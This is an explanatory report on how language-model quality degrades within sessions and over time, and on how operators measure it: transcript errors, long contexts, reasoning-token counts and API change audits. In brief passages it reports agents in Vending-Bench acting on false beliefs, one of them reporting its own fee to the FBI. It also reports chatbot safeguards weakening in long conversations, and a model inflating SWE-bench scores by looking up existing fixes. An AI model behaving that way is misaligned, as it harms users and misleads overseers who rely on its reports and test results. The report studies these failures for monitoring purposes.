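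These results depend on strong assumptions, including that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones and that a two-hour task is equivalent to the first two hours of a longer one. If tasks become harder for an agent faster than they become longer for a human, the data would look the same even if the agent did not decline during a session. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants derived much of its mathematics. Researchers need to vary the length of the same task to find out whether risk rises within a session.

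### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn gives the model one word, and it must add that word's number to a running total.

The study measured exposure and impairment separately. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, which has to fall over time even if the error rate is constant. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the total changed by the right amount in a given turn, whether or not the total was correct before. Exposure alone would not change turn accuracy.

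Accuracy per turn fell as runs got longer. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduced their accuracy. Length had little effect on models with more than 200 billion weights. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even for the largest models. A plausible reason is that training teaches a model to continue text in the way that fits best, which after a series of wrong sums means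 giving another wrong sum.

Şenol's dialogues support the same conclusion, since accuracy recovered when an exact summary replaced the transcript. Sinha and colleagues also found that removing earlier history reduced the effect, while telling the model to check its own answers did not fully eliminate it.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not have the problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The effect is probably less important for current reasoning models, at least when they can work out each answer afresh. But the task is artificial, and an agent that edits a program has to build on its earlier work, including the faulty parts.

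Reasoning also let models take many more steps within a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. If the risk per step is constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000. Because two models from the same year can differ this much, a session-length limit that suits one model may be far too strict or too lax for another.

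### Long inputs without earlier mistakes

Long inputs can reduce accuracy even when the model has not yet written anything. In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking a question about it. They kept the sentence and question the same but used eight text lengths and placed the sentence at eleven different positions. Chroma makes software that finds relevant passages for AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs do harm, but it published the code for repeating the tests.

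Accuracy fell as the input grew longer in all the experiments. It fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning, and when the text contained near misses, such as advice from a college professor when the question asked about advice from a college classmate. One near miss lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and these differences grew with the length of the input. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference.

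For monitoring, the number of tokens in the context is a better measure than hours or turns. An agent that opens a long manual in its first minute has a longer context than an hour-long chat with a user. But token count alone won't predict accuracy, because 100,000 tokens of similar contracts are more confusing than 100,000 tokens in which only one passage is relevant to the question.

### A loss that appears by the second turn

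A conversation can also go wrong while it is still short. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving a maths problem. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times per condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

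When the instruction was split across several turns of a conversation, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model got the full instruction at once. This was despite the models' advantage in the conversations, where they could offer a new answer at each turn and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct. When a single message listed all the pieces, performance was 95% of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

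Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to separate lost ability from lost reliability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly how well the model does in a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

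The split between aptitude and unreliability is not clean. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that solves an instruction in only two of ten runs still gets the full aptitude score. A drop from ten successes to two would therefore count entirely as unreliability, although most users would call it a loss of ability. The figures do show that the models could often still solve the task, and that one failed conversation is weak evidence of what a model can do.

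The number of turns had little effect on the loss in performance. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Laban and colleagues split the same 31 instructions into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight. Performance had already dropped with two pieces, and finer splits made little further difference. A monitor that warned after 50 turns would therefore miss nearly all of the decline.

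The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full answer too early and then stick to it. GPT-4o scored 91% when it received all the pieces in one message and 77% when it received the same list at the end of a conversation that had already revealed them one by one. The final message contained the same information in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have caused the 14-point difference.

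The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others, perhaps because their longer answers contained more assumptions. More reasoning can correct an arithmetic mistake, but it can't supply a requirement that the user hasn't mentioned yet. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the loss to a misunderstanding of what the user wants, not to a lack of capability, and reports a method that reduces the loss significantly across several models.

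### Months in charge of a vending machine

Agents may work for much longer than a conversation lasts. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to run, with $500 to start and a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to order goods by email, get the machine restocked and set prices. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, but the agent could save notes. Each model had five runs.

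Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Runs usually broke down after the same small mistake. On the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived and tried to restock the machine. The attempt failed because the goods came later in the day. A person would have waited and tried again, but the agents started working on a problem that did not exist. In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model declared the business closed and then wrote to the FBI to report the daily fee as a crime.

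Backlund and Petersson tested whether the breakdowns happened because the context had filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the 30,000-token context filled up.

| Model | Sales stopped | Context full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | day 102 | day 51 |
| o3-mini | day 86 | day 52 |
| GPT-4o | day 65 | day 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | day 35 | day 33 |
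| Gemini 2.0 Pro | day 25 | day 111 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | day 8 | day 32 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the day a model's context filled up and the day it stopped selling was 0.167. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so even a strong relation is possible. The individual cases are better evidence against a close link, since Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context had filled up and Haiku stopped 24 days before. A longer context may still have done some harm, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger context than with a smaller one.

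The breakdowns all involved a false belief about the state of the business. A longer run exposes the agent to more chances of forming one. Once the belief is in the transcript, later messages repeat it and build on it, so the agent rarely recovers. The risk therefore jumps when a false belief enters the transcript, and the number of days elapsed doesn't show whether that has happened. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run did recover, after the model noticed that a delivery email was dated later than its attempt to restock.

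All these models are old, and newer ones may well avoid this mistake. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test of agents that run vending machines, notes that the successor to *Vending-Bench* covers a full simulated year. *AutoVend* tracks how performance changes over time because the final result shows little about why an agent failed.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Conversation length can also affect what a chatbot refuses to do. After a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones (THE Journal, *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*, 2025). OpenAI gave the example that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates the safeguards after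 many messages over a long period (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*).

Longer conversations are more likely to contain an unsafe reply even if the model doesn't get worse, because they contain more replies. If one reply in a thousand is unsafe, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one. But OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows, which would make later replies more likely to be unsafe. Researchers can measure this effect by putting the same message at the beginning of some conversations and at the end of others, and comparing the replies.

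In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced an update that made responses short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less frequent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company put the updated model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own figure, and we can't tell from a single figure for long conversations how much safer short ones are.

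OpenAI has since added short summaries of safety-relevant context to catch risks that only become clear over time. OpenAI reports that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could cause errors in the model's later replies.

### When to count and when to test

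A limit on session length is sensible when an operator has measured turn accuracy at different lengths, for the same system and kind of work, and found that it falls steadily as sessions get longer. The limit is easy to apply and needs no labels. The operator has to measure again after changing the model or how the software summarises old text, since either change can alter the lengths at which accuracy falls or make the decline less steep.

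Ordinary logs are a poor basis for estimating how a model's performance changes with session length. People abandon conversations that go badly, which makes the remaining long ones look better, but hard problems also take more turns, which has the opposite effect. A comparison is fair only if the same question comes up early in some sessions and late in others.

When the damage depends on what is in the transcript, only a test inside the session will find it. The lack of any hidden fatigue makes such a test easy to run:

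1. Copy the transcript of a live session, so that the test can't disturb the user's work.
2. Ask a question with a known answer at the end of the copy.
3. Ask the same question in a new session that contains only a verified summary of the current state.
4. Repeat with other questions and compare the two success rates.

The difference in accuracy between the two conditions measures the harm done by the accumulated text. An operator needs about 140 questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85%. If earlier tests have firmly established the 95% figure, about 50 questions asked in copies of a single session are enough to judge that session. The main drawback is that the model has to process a long transcript many times, although a cache reduces this work.

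A simpler check is often possible for agents because the true state of their work is recorded somewhere. The software around a vending agent could compare the agent's stock list with the actual inventory every morning and correct the list when they differ. This would have caught the typical *Vending-Bench* mistake on the day it happened, whether that was day 8 or day 102. Similarly, a programming assistant can run the project's tests after each change instead of relying on its notes that they passed.

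If the new session in step 3 loads the same faulty stored notes as the old one, both will give the same wrong answer and the comparison will show no loss. The operator has to check the notes against the original records or leave them out of the new session.

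## Thinking tokens and response time as signs of quality

Providers usually charge for the thinking tokens that a reasoning model writes before it answers, so an operator gets a count with every answer. Many services also let users control how much the model thinks by choosing a reasoning effort, such as low, medium or high. If more thinking reliably meant better answers, an operator could monitor quality just by watching the count.

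### What more effort buys

*CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer a sequence of six events from physical observations. An answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence is right. Both models below answered the same 200 questions at each setting.

| Model | Effort | Mean thinking tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 472 | 59.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 1,218 | 67.0% |
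| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 3,287 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 1,786 | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 5,280 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 5,773 | 6.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 13.5 points higher with seven times as much thinking. The questions were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gain. Moving this model from high to medium effort would cut its thinking tokens by 63% and lower its score by about six points, although a six-point difference on 200 questions could be chance.

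Raising effort from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points to the scores of the GPT-6 and Claude models on *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests models on company data work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which followed complaints about a lowered effort default, states that "in general, the longer the model thinks, the better the output."

Extra reasoning effort adds little when a model already does well at a task. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. GPT-5.5 scored 95.0% at low effort and 95.6% at its highest setting, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3%. A cut in effort that badly degrades one service may therefore not noticeably affect another.

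Some of the measured gain from higher effort also comes from looking up existing fixes rather than from better reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. With the history removed and internet access restricted, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A new bug has no official fix to look up, so the original scores probably overstate how much higher effort helps users.

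### Tasks where longer reasoning does harm

Gemini 3.8 Flash did much worse on *CaveBench* at high effort than at medium, though it used only 9% more thinking. The drop is too large to be chance. Qwen 3.8 Max also scored lower at high effort than at medium on *Argo-Bench*. Its longer reasoning filled its context sooner, and it was the only model that ran out of context.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They varied length in two ways. In one, they asked the model to think more or less. In the other, they let it choose, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. They used three main types of task:

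- **Counting with distractions.** The prompt mentions, say, an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. When told to think longer, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with irrelevant maths and to about 80% with irrelevant code.
- **Predicting grades.** The model estimates a student's grade from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours are the best guide, but with more reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its errors grew. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this.
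- **Logic puzzles.** The model works out who lives where from a list of clues. When models chose their own length, the longer answers were less accurate. When the researchers set the amount of thinking, the results were mixed, and o3 improved on the largest puzzles.

DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop in accuracy, from 70% to 30% on counting questions with five pieces of irrelevant maths. The drop appeared only when the model chose how long to think. One explanation is that confusion made its answers both long and wrong, in which case shortening them would not have helped. However, asking the model to think more changed the length only modestly, so the requests may have been too weak to test this. The results for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that extra thinking itself does harm.

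Gema and colleagues searched for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and they tested models from 2025. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. The study shows that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

### Hard questions take more thinking

Suppose half of a chatbot's questions are easy and half are hard. It uses 500 thinking tokens on each easy question and gets 95% right, and it uses 2,000 on each hard question and gets 60% right. Across all questions, answers that took more thinking are wrong more often. But if the chatbot thought twice as long about every question, it might get 96% of the easy ones and 68% of the hard ones right. An operator who cut thinking because of the overall pattern would then make the service worse.

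The same confusion affects monitoring. In the table, the provider's cut lowers accuracy to 94% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones.

| Change | Tokens per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,250 | 77.5% |
| Easy questions rise to 80% | 800 | 88% |
| Provider cuts thinking by 36% | 800 | 74% |
| Hard questions rise to 80% | 1,700 | 67% |

When thinking falls to 800 tokens, accuracy can either rise by 10.5 points or drop by 3.5. Accuracy is lowest when the chatbot uses the most thinking tokens, although the system has not changed.

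Models tend to think longer about harder problems. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that five models reasoned longer on puzzles that took people longer, but the rank correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.30. In *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning length for wrong answers was 1.3 to 4.8 times that for right answers, depending on the test. The ranges overlapped so much that length was a poor guide to whether any single answer was right.

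*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that among repeated answers to the same question, shorter ones were generally more accurate, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between length and accuracy. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly for questions that a model solves only some of the time. On those, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in a typical correct answer or slightly shorter, and it fell when the reasoning was longer or shorter than that.

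How well an answer's length predicts whether it is wrong also depends on the model and the kind of question. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% of maths problems right at its best length but only 44.4% in the longest tenth of its answers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right in its longest tenth, a few points below its best. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that length separated right from wrong maths answers well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, but separated them less well on other kinds of question for all eight models tested.

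### Looking inside the model

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much work goes into each token instead of counting tokens. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can extract a provisional prediction of the next token after each layer. For an easy token, such as "and" in a stock phrase, the prediction settles early. The paper counts a token as deep-thinking if its prediction comes close to the final one only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in an answer.

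The researchers tested eight combinations of model and effort setting on four sets of maths and science questions, with 25 answers per question. For each set, they sorted the answers into five groups by each measure in turn and correlated that measure with the groups' accuracy. The average correlation was −0.59 for token count, 0.61 for the best confidence measure and 0.69 for the deep-thinking ratio.

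These correlations are weaker than they look. Each is calculated from only five data points, and the groups mix easy and hard questions, so the token result partly repeats the chatbot example. Assuming that shorter answers are better would give a correlation of 0.59, almost as good as the best confidence measure.

The correlation between token count and accuracy also changed sign with the effort setting. For GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, longer answers were more accurate on three of the four question sets. At high effort, they were less accurate on all four, with correlations between −0.76 and −0.97. An operator who learned at low effort that longer answers were better would draw the wrong conclusion after raising the setting.

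In another experiment, the model answered each problem 48 times, and the researchers took a majority vote among half of the answers. On a 2025 maths competition, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort scored 86.7% with the longest half and 87.3% with the shortest half, so length made almost no difference. It scored 94.7% with the half that had the highest deep-thinking ratio. This was only slightly better than the 92.7% from a vote among all 48 answers, though it used half the tokens. Measuring the deep-thinking ratio requires access to the model's layers, which customers of a closed service don't have.

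### When the system changes

Token counts are not directly comparable across models. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), thinking tokens per trial never fell as effort rose, but the models' highest averages ranged from 1,076 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,611 for GPT-5.2. Switching between those two models would change the count about sevenfold, regardless of quality. A better model may also need fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares commercial models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on its general index while using fewer tokens per task when both ran at maximum effort.

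Changes to the surrounding software can matter just as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol played unfamiliar puzzle games. The standard test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

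OpenAI ran this comparison on its own model, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a similar result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software that kept the reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and it used 49% fewer tokens on games it solved both with and without that software. An update that accidentally discarded reasoning would therefore lower quality and raise the token count, whereas a cut in effort usually lowers both. A monitor that flagged only falling token counts would miss such an update.

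Some models use adaptive thinking, adjusting how long they think at each turn. When a user moves from a difficult design question to small corrections, the thinking-token count will fall because the requests are easier. The names of effort settings don't help much in interpreting the count. *Argo-Bench* notes, for example, that Kimi K3 treats medium effort as high.

Providers may also hide the reasoning or show only a summary, and a summary's length may not reflect the length of the full reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) left o3 and o4-mini out of its length analysis because OpenAI does not disclose their actual reasoning. Customers may still see a token count on their bill, but they can't check it against the text. Sun and colleagues argue that providers should make these charges verifiable.

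### Response time and cost per task

Response time adds the condition of the servers to the amount of thinking. Roughly,

response time = waiting time + time to read the prompt + output tokens / writing speed

A response of 2,000 tokens, including thinking, takes 20 seconds to generate at 100 tokens a second and 40 seconds if a busy server slows to 50. The delay doesn't make the answer worse. If the provider also relieves the server by reducing thinking, so that the model generates only 1,000 tokens, the time returns to 20 seconds. A monitor of response time then shows nothing unusual, although quality may have dropped. Failed requests can also add delay. If a request times out after 30 seconds and the software resends it, the user waits 30 seconds longer for what may be the same answer.

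Cost per task depends on prices and on how many times an agent calls the model, as well as on thinking. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort. Without reasoning, the agent made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4, and each call reprocessed the growing transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern on SWE-bench Pro. Its average cost on tasks it solved at every level rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high.

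ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra with the standard software show how little cost can reveal.

| Effort | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The best score also cost the least, presumably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it. But the worst score cost less than three of the better ones. Models of similar quality can also differ widely in cost. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the average cost per task at $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 and $1.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored within a point of each other on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol also took 61% less time.

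Cost is more informative when software retries each task until the result passes a check. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, a finished task costs $2 on average. If the success rate falls to 40%, the average rises to $2.50. But the check already tests quality directly, so the operator can count passes instead and avoid adjusting for price changes.

### A sudden change on the same tasks

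Token counts still help operators notice that someone has changed the system. The operator runs the same prompts every day, with the same model name and settings, and compares each prompt's thinking-token count with that prompt's earlier average, so that differences in question difficulty don't affect the result.

Counting thinking tokens can reveal a change much faster than measuring accuracy. Suppose a provider silently moved GPT-6.1 Sol from high to medium effort, with the same effects as on *CaveBench*, where accuracy fell from 73% to 67% and thinking tokens fell by 63%. Detecting the drop in accuracy with 80% probability would take about 450 runs, or nine days at 50 runs a day, even with a precisely known baseline. The drop in thinking tokens would be clear on the first day. Even if the count for a single prompt typically varied by half from one run to the next, the average over 50 prompts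 would vary by only about 7%.

The operator should investigate rises as well as falls, since lost reasoning can make a model think longer. After a sudden change in either direction, the operator should run those 450 tests at once instead of over nine days. The operator shouldn't assume that quality has fallen, because the provider may have installed a more efficient model under the same name. Quality can also fall while the count stays steady. For example, a chatbot that still names last year's finance minister may think for as long as it did when that answer was right.

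## Outside tests of commercial language models over time

Most customers of a language model can't inspect its weights, its prompts or the machines it runs on, so they can test it for changes only by sending it the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. A tester can score the answers for quality or just check whether the service still behaves as before, which is much cheaper.

### The prime-number test

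In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered. One task was to say whether a number is prime. In the first figures, which Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version got 97.6% of 500 numbers right and the June version got 2.4%.

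All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, which are not prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither could really do the task. In the answers the researchers examined, the March version listed the possible divisors but did not try them.

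Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do if prompted well) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They write that a model gets its capabilities from its long initial training, and that fine-tuning, the cheaper training that companies regularly repeat afterwards, mainly changes behaviour.

A test with equal numbers of primes and composites can distinguish a change in the answer a model usually gives from a loss of its ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy on such a test is the average of the accuracy on primes and the accuracy on composites. If a model that is only guessing switches its usual answer, one accuracy rises and the other falls, so it scores about 50% before and after. The overall score drops if a model could tell primes from composites and loses that ability.

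Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This drop may not reflect a lost ability, because most randomly chosen composites are easy to identify. About two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range used, end in an even digit or a 5, and no prime in that range does. Checking only the last digit would therefore give about 84% accuracy, the same as the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30, which made this shortcut useless.

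The gap also depended on the prompt, which included an instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap came from the June version not following the instruction. To show that a capability is gone, a tester therefore needs several prompts as well as a balanced set of questions. In slides from October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability and that users needed slightly different prompts.

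A customer whose software depends on the old prompt gets worse results in either case, so both count as degradation. The difference affects the remedy, because a new prompt may restore the results if the model still has the capability.

### Repeated quality tests

Marginlab's daily coding test is one of several series that measure quality directly. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting the band gap, an electrical property of materials. One model's typical error changed by nearly half a unit within a day, which the study attributes to a change OpenAI made on 20 November 2024. If a researcher had screened half of a set of materials before that date and half after it, the two sets of results would have been incompatible.

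Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers scored 0.63 out of 1 on average, with no significant trend. However, the scores seemed to follow daily and weekly cycles, which together moved the expected score by up to 0.14. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computation when demand is high, but they did not observe the servers.

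They attribute about 20% of the variation to these rhythms. That may be an overestimate, because six waves of the size they report would explain only about 10% if the ten answers at each time were independent. The study also used only one problem. Testers can guard against such rhythms without extra effort by running every test at the same hours and on the same days of the week.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) runs about 100 everyday tasks on leading models once a day, for less than $50 a run. A trial from 20 to 28 July suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol may have got worse, and on 29 July OpenAI reported changes to the model. The timing is consistent with the trial's result, but the trial lasted only nine days. In the second half of August, the three best models often swapped places. Chance could explain much of this, since a model that gets 80% of 100 tasks right has a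 margin of error of about ±8 points from chance alone.

An earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Testers don't need correct answers to check whether a service behaves the same as a reference. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send each prompt several times to both the service and the reference. The reference can be the same service at an earlier date or, if the developer has published the weights, a copy that the testers run themselves.

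They measure the similarity k of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The distance between the two sets of answers is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average k within the reference + average k within the service − 2 × average k between them

Suppose every answer is one word, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference returns "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the service returns "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two service answers match with probability 0.52, and a reference answer matches a service answer with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18. It would be zero if both returned "yes" at the same rate.

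Two samples from an unchanged model will also differ a little. To see how much, the tester can pool the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and compute the MMD. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as compressed weights with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that host Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one company's offer of one model. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had published. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the usual 16-bit version, which made the test lenient in that respect. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together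 AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that the company did not see the results before publication.

### Tracking the probability of a single token

Some services return each token with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Testers can use these to see directly that a token's probability has fallen from, say, 62% to 58%, a change that would take hundreds of answers to notice from the chosen tokens alone.

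Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log probabilities that come with it. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes each request together with varying others. The method therefore averages several replies and computes

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

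where āᵢ is the average log probability of token i and n is the number of different tokens in the lists. Random reshuffling again shows how large S gets by chance.

Checking log probabilities every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions. To compare sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small models. The AUROC, here the chance that a test gives an altered copy a higher distance than an unaltered one, was 0.92 for log probabilities, 0.88 for the algebra questions and 0.67 for model equality testing. Log probabilities could reveal a single step of fine-tuning. They could also reveal the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas model equality testing detected removal only when about half of the weights were gone. Chauvin and colleagues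 invented the log-probability method and ran these comparisons themselves, on models with at most 8 billion weights.

The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, return log probabilities. A later method needs only the text of the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the best reply. They then set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses, as low as possible. If the scores of the two tokens differ by d and the temperature is T, the model picks the leading one with probability

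p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose a small update moves d from 0 to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50% to 51%, which nobody would notice. At 0.01 it rises to 99%, so a service that used to give two replies equally often now almost always gives the same one. With five such prompts and three replies to each, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

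### How often services change

Some audits compare a service with a reference model, and others compare it with its own earlier behavior. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference model and asks questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including ones that it always gets wrong in the same way.

| Audit | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Published weights | 11 of 31 endpoints differed |
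| Fang and colleagues | Reference models | 7 of 28 endpoints differed |
| Log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues | The same endpoint, one day to the next | 37 suspected changes at 29 of 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues | The same endpoint at the start | Lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days |

The log-probability results come to 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and the border-input results to about 2.4. The border-input study selected cheap endpoints, which may explain part of the difference. In the log-probability study, 34 of the 37 changes affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. That study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

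Outsiders can rarely confirm the changes they detect. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. One border-input alarm did match an entry in Together AI's public changelog for 29 January 2026, which announced that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights would now go to a different one with 14 billion.

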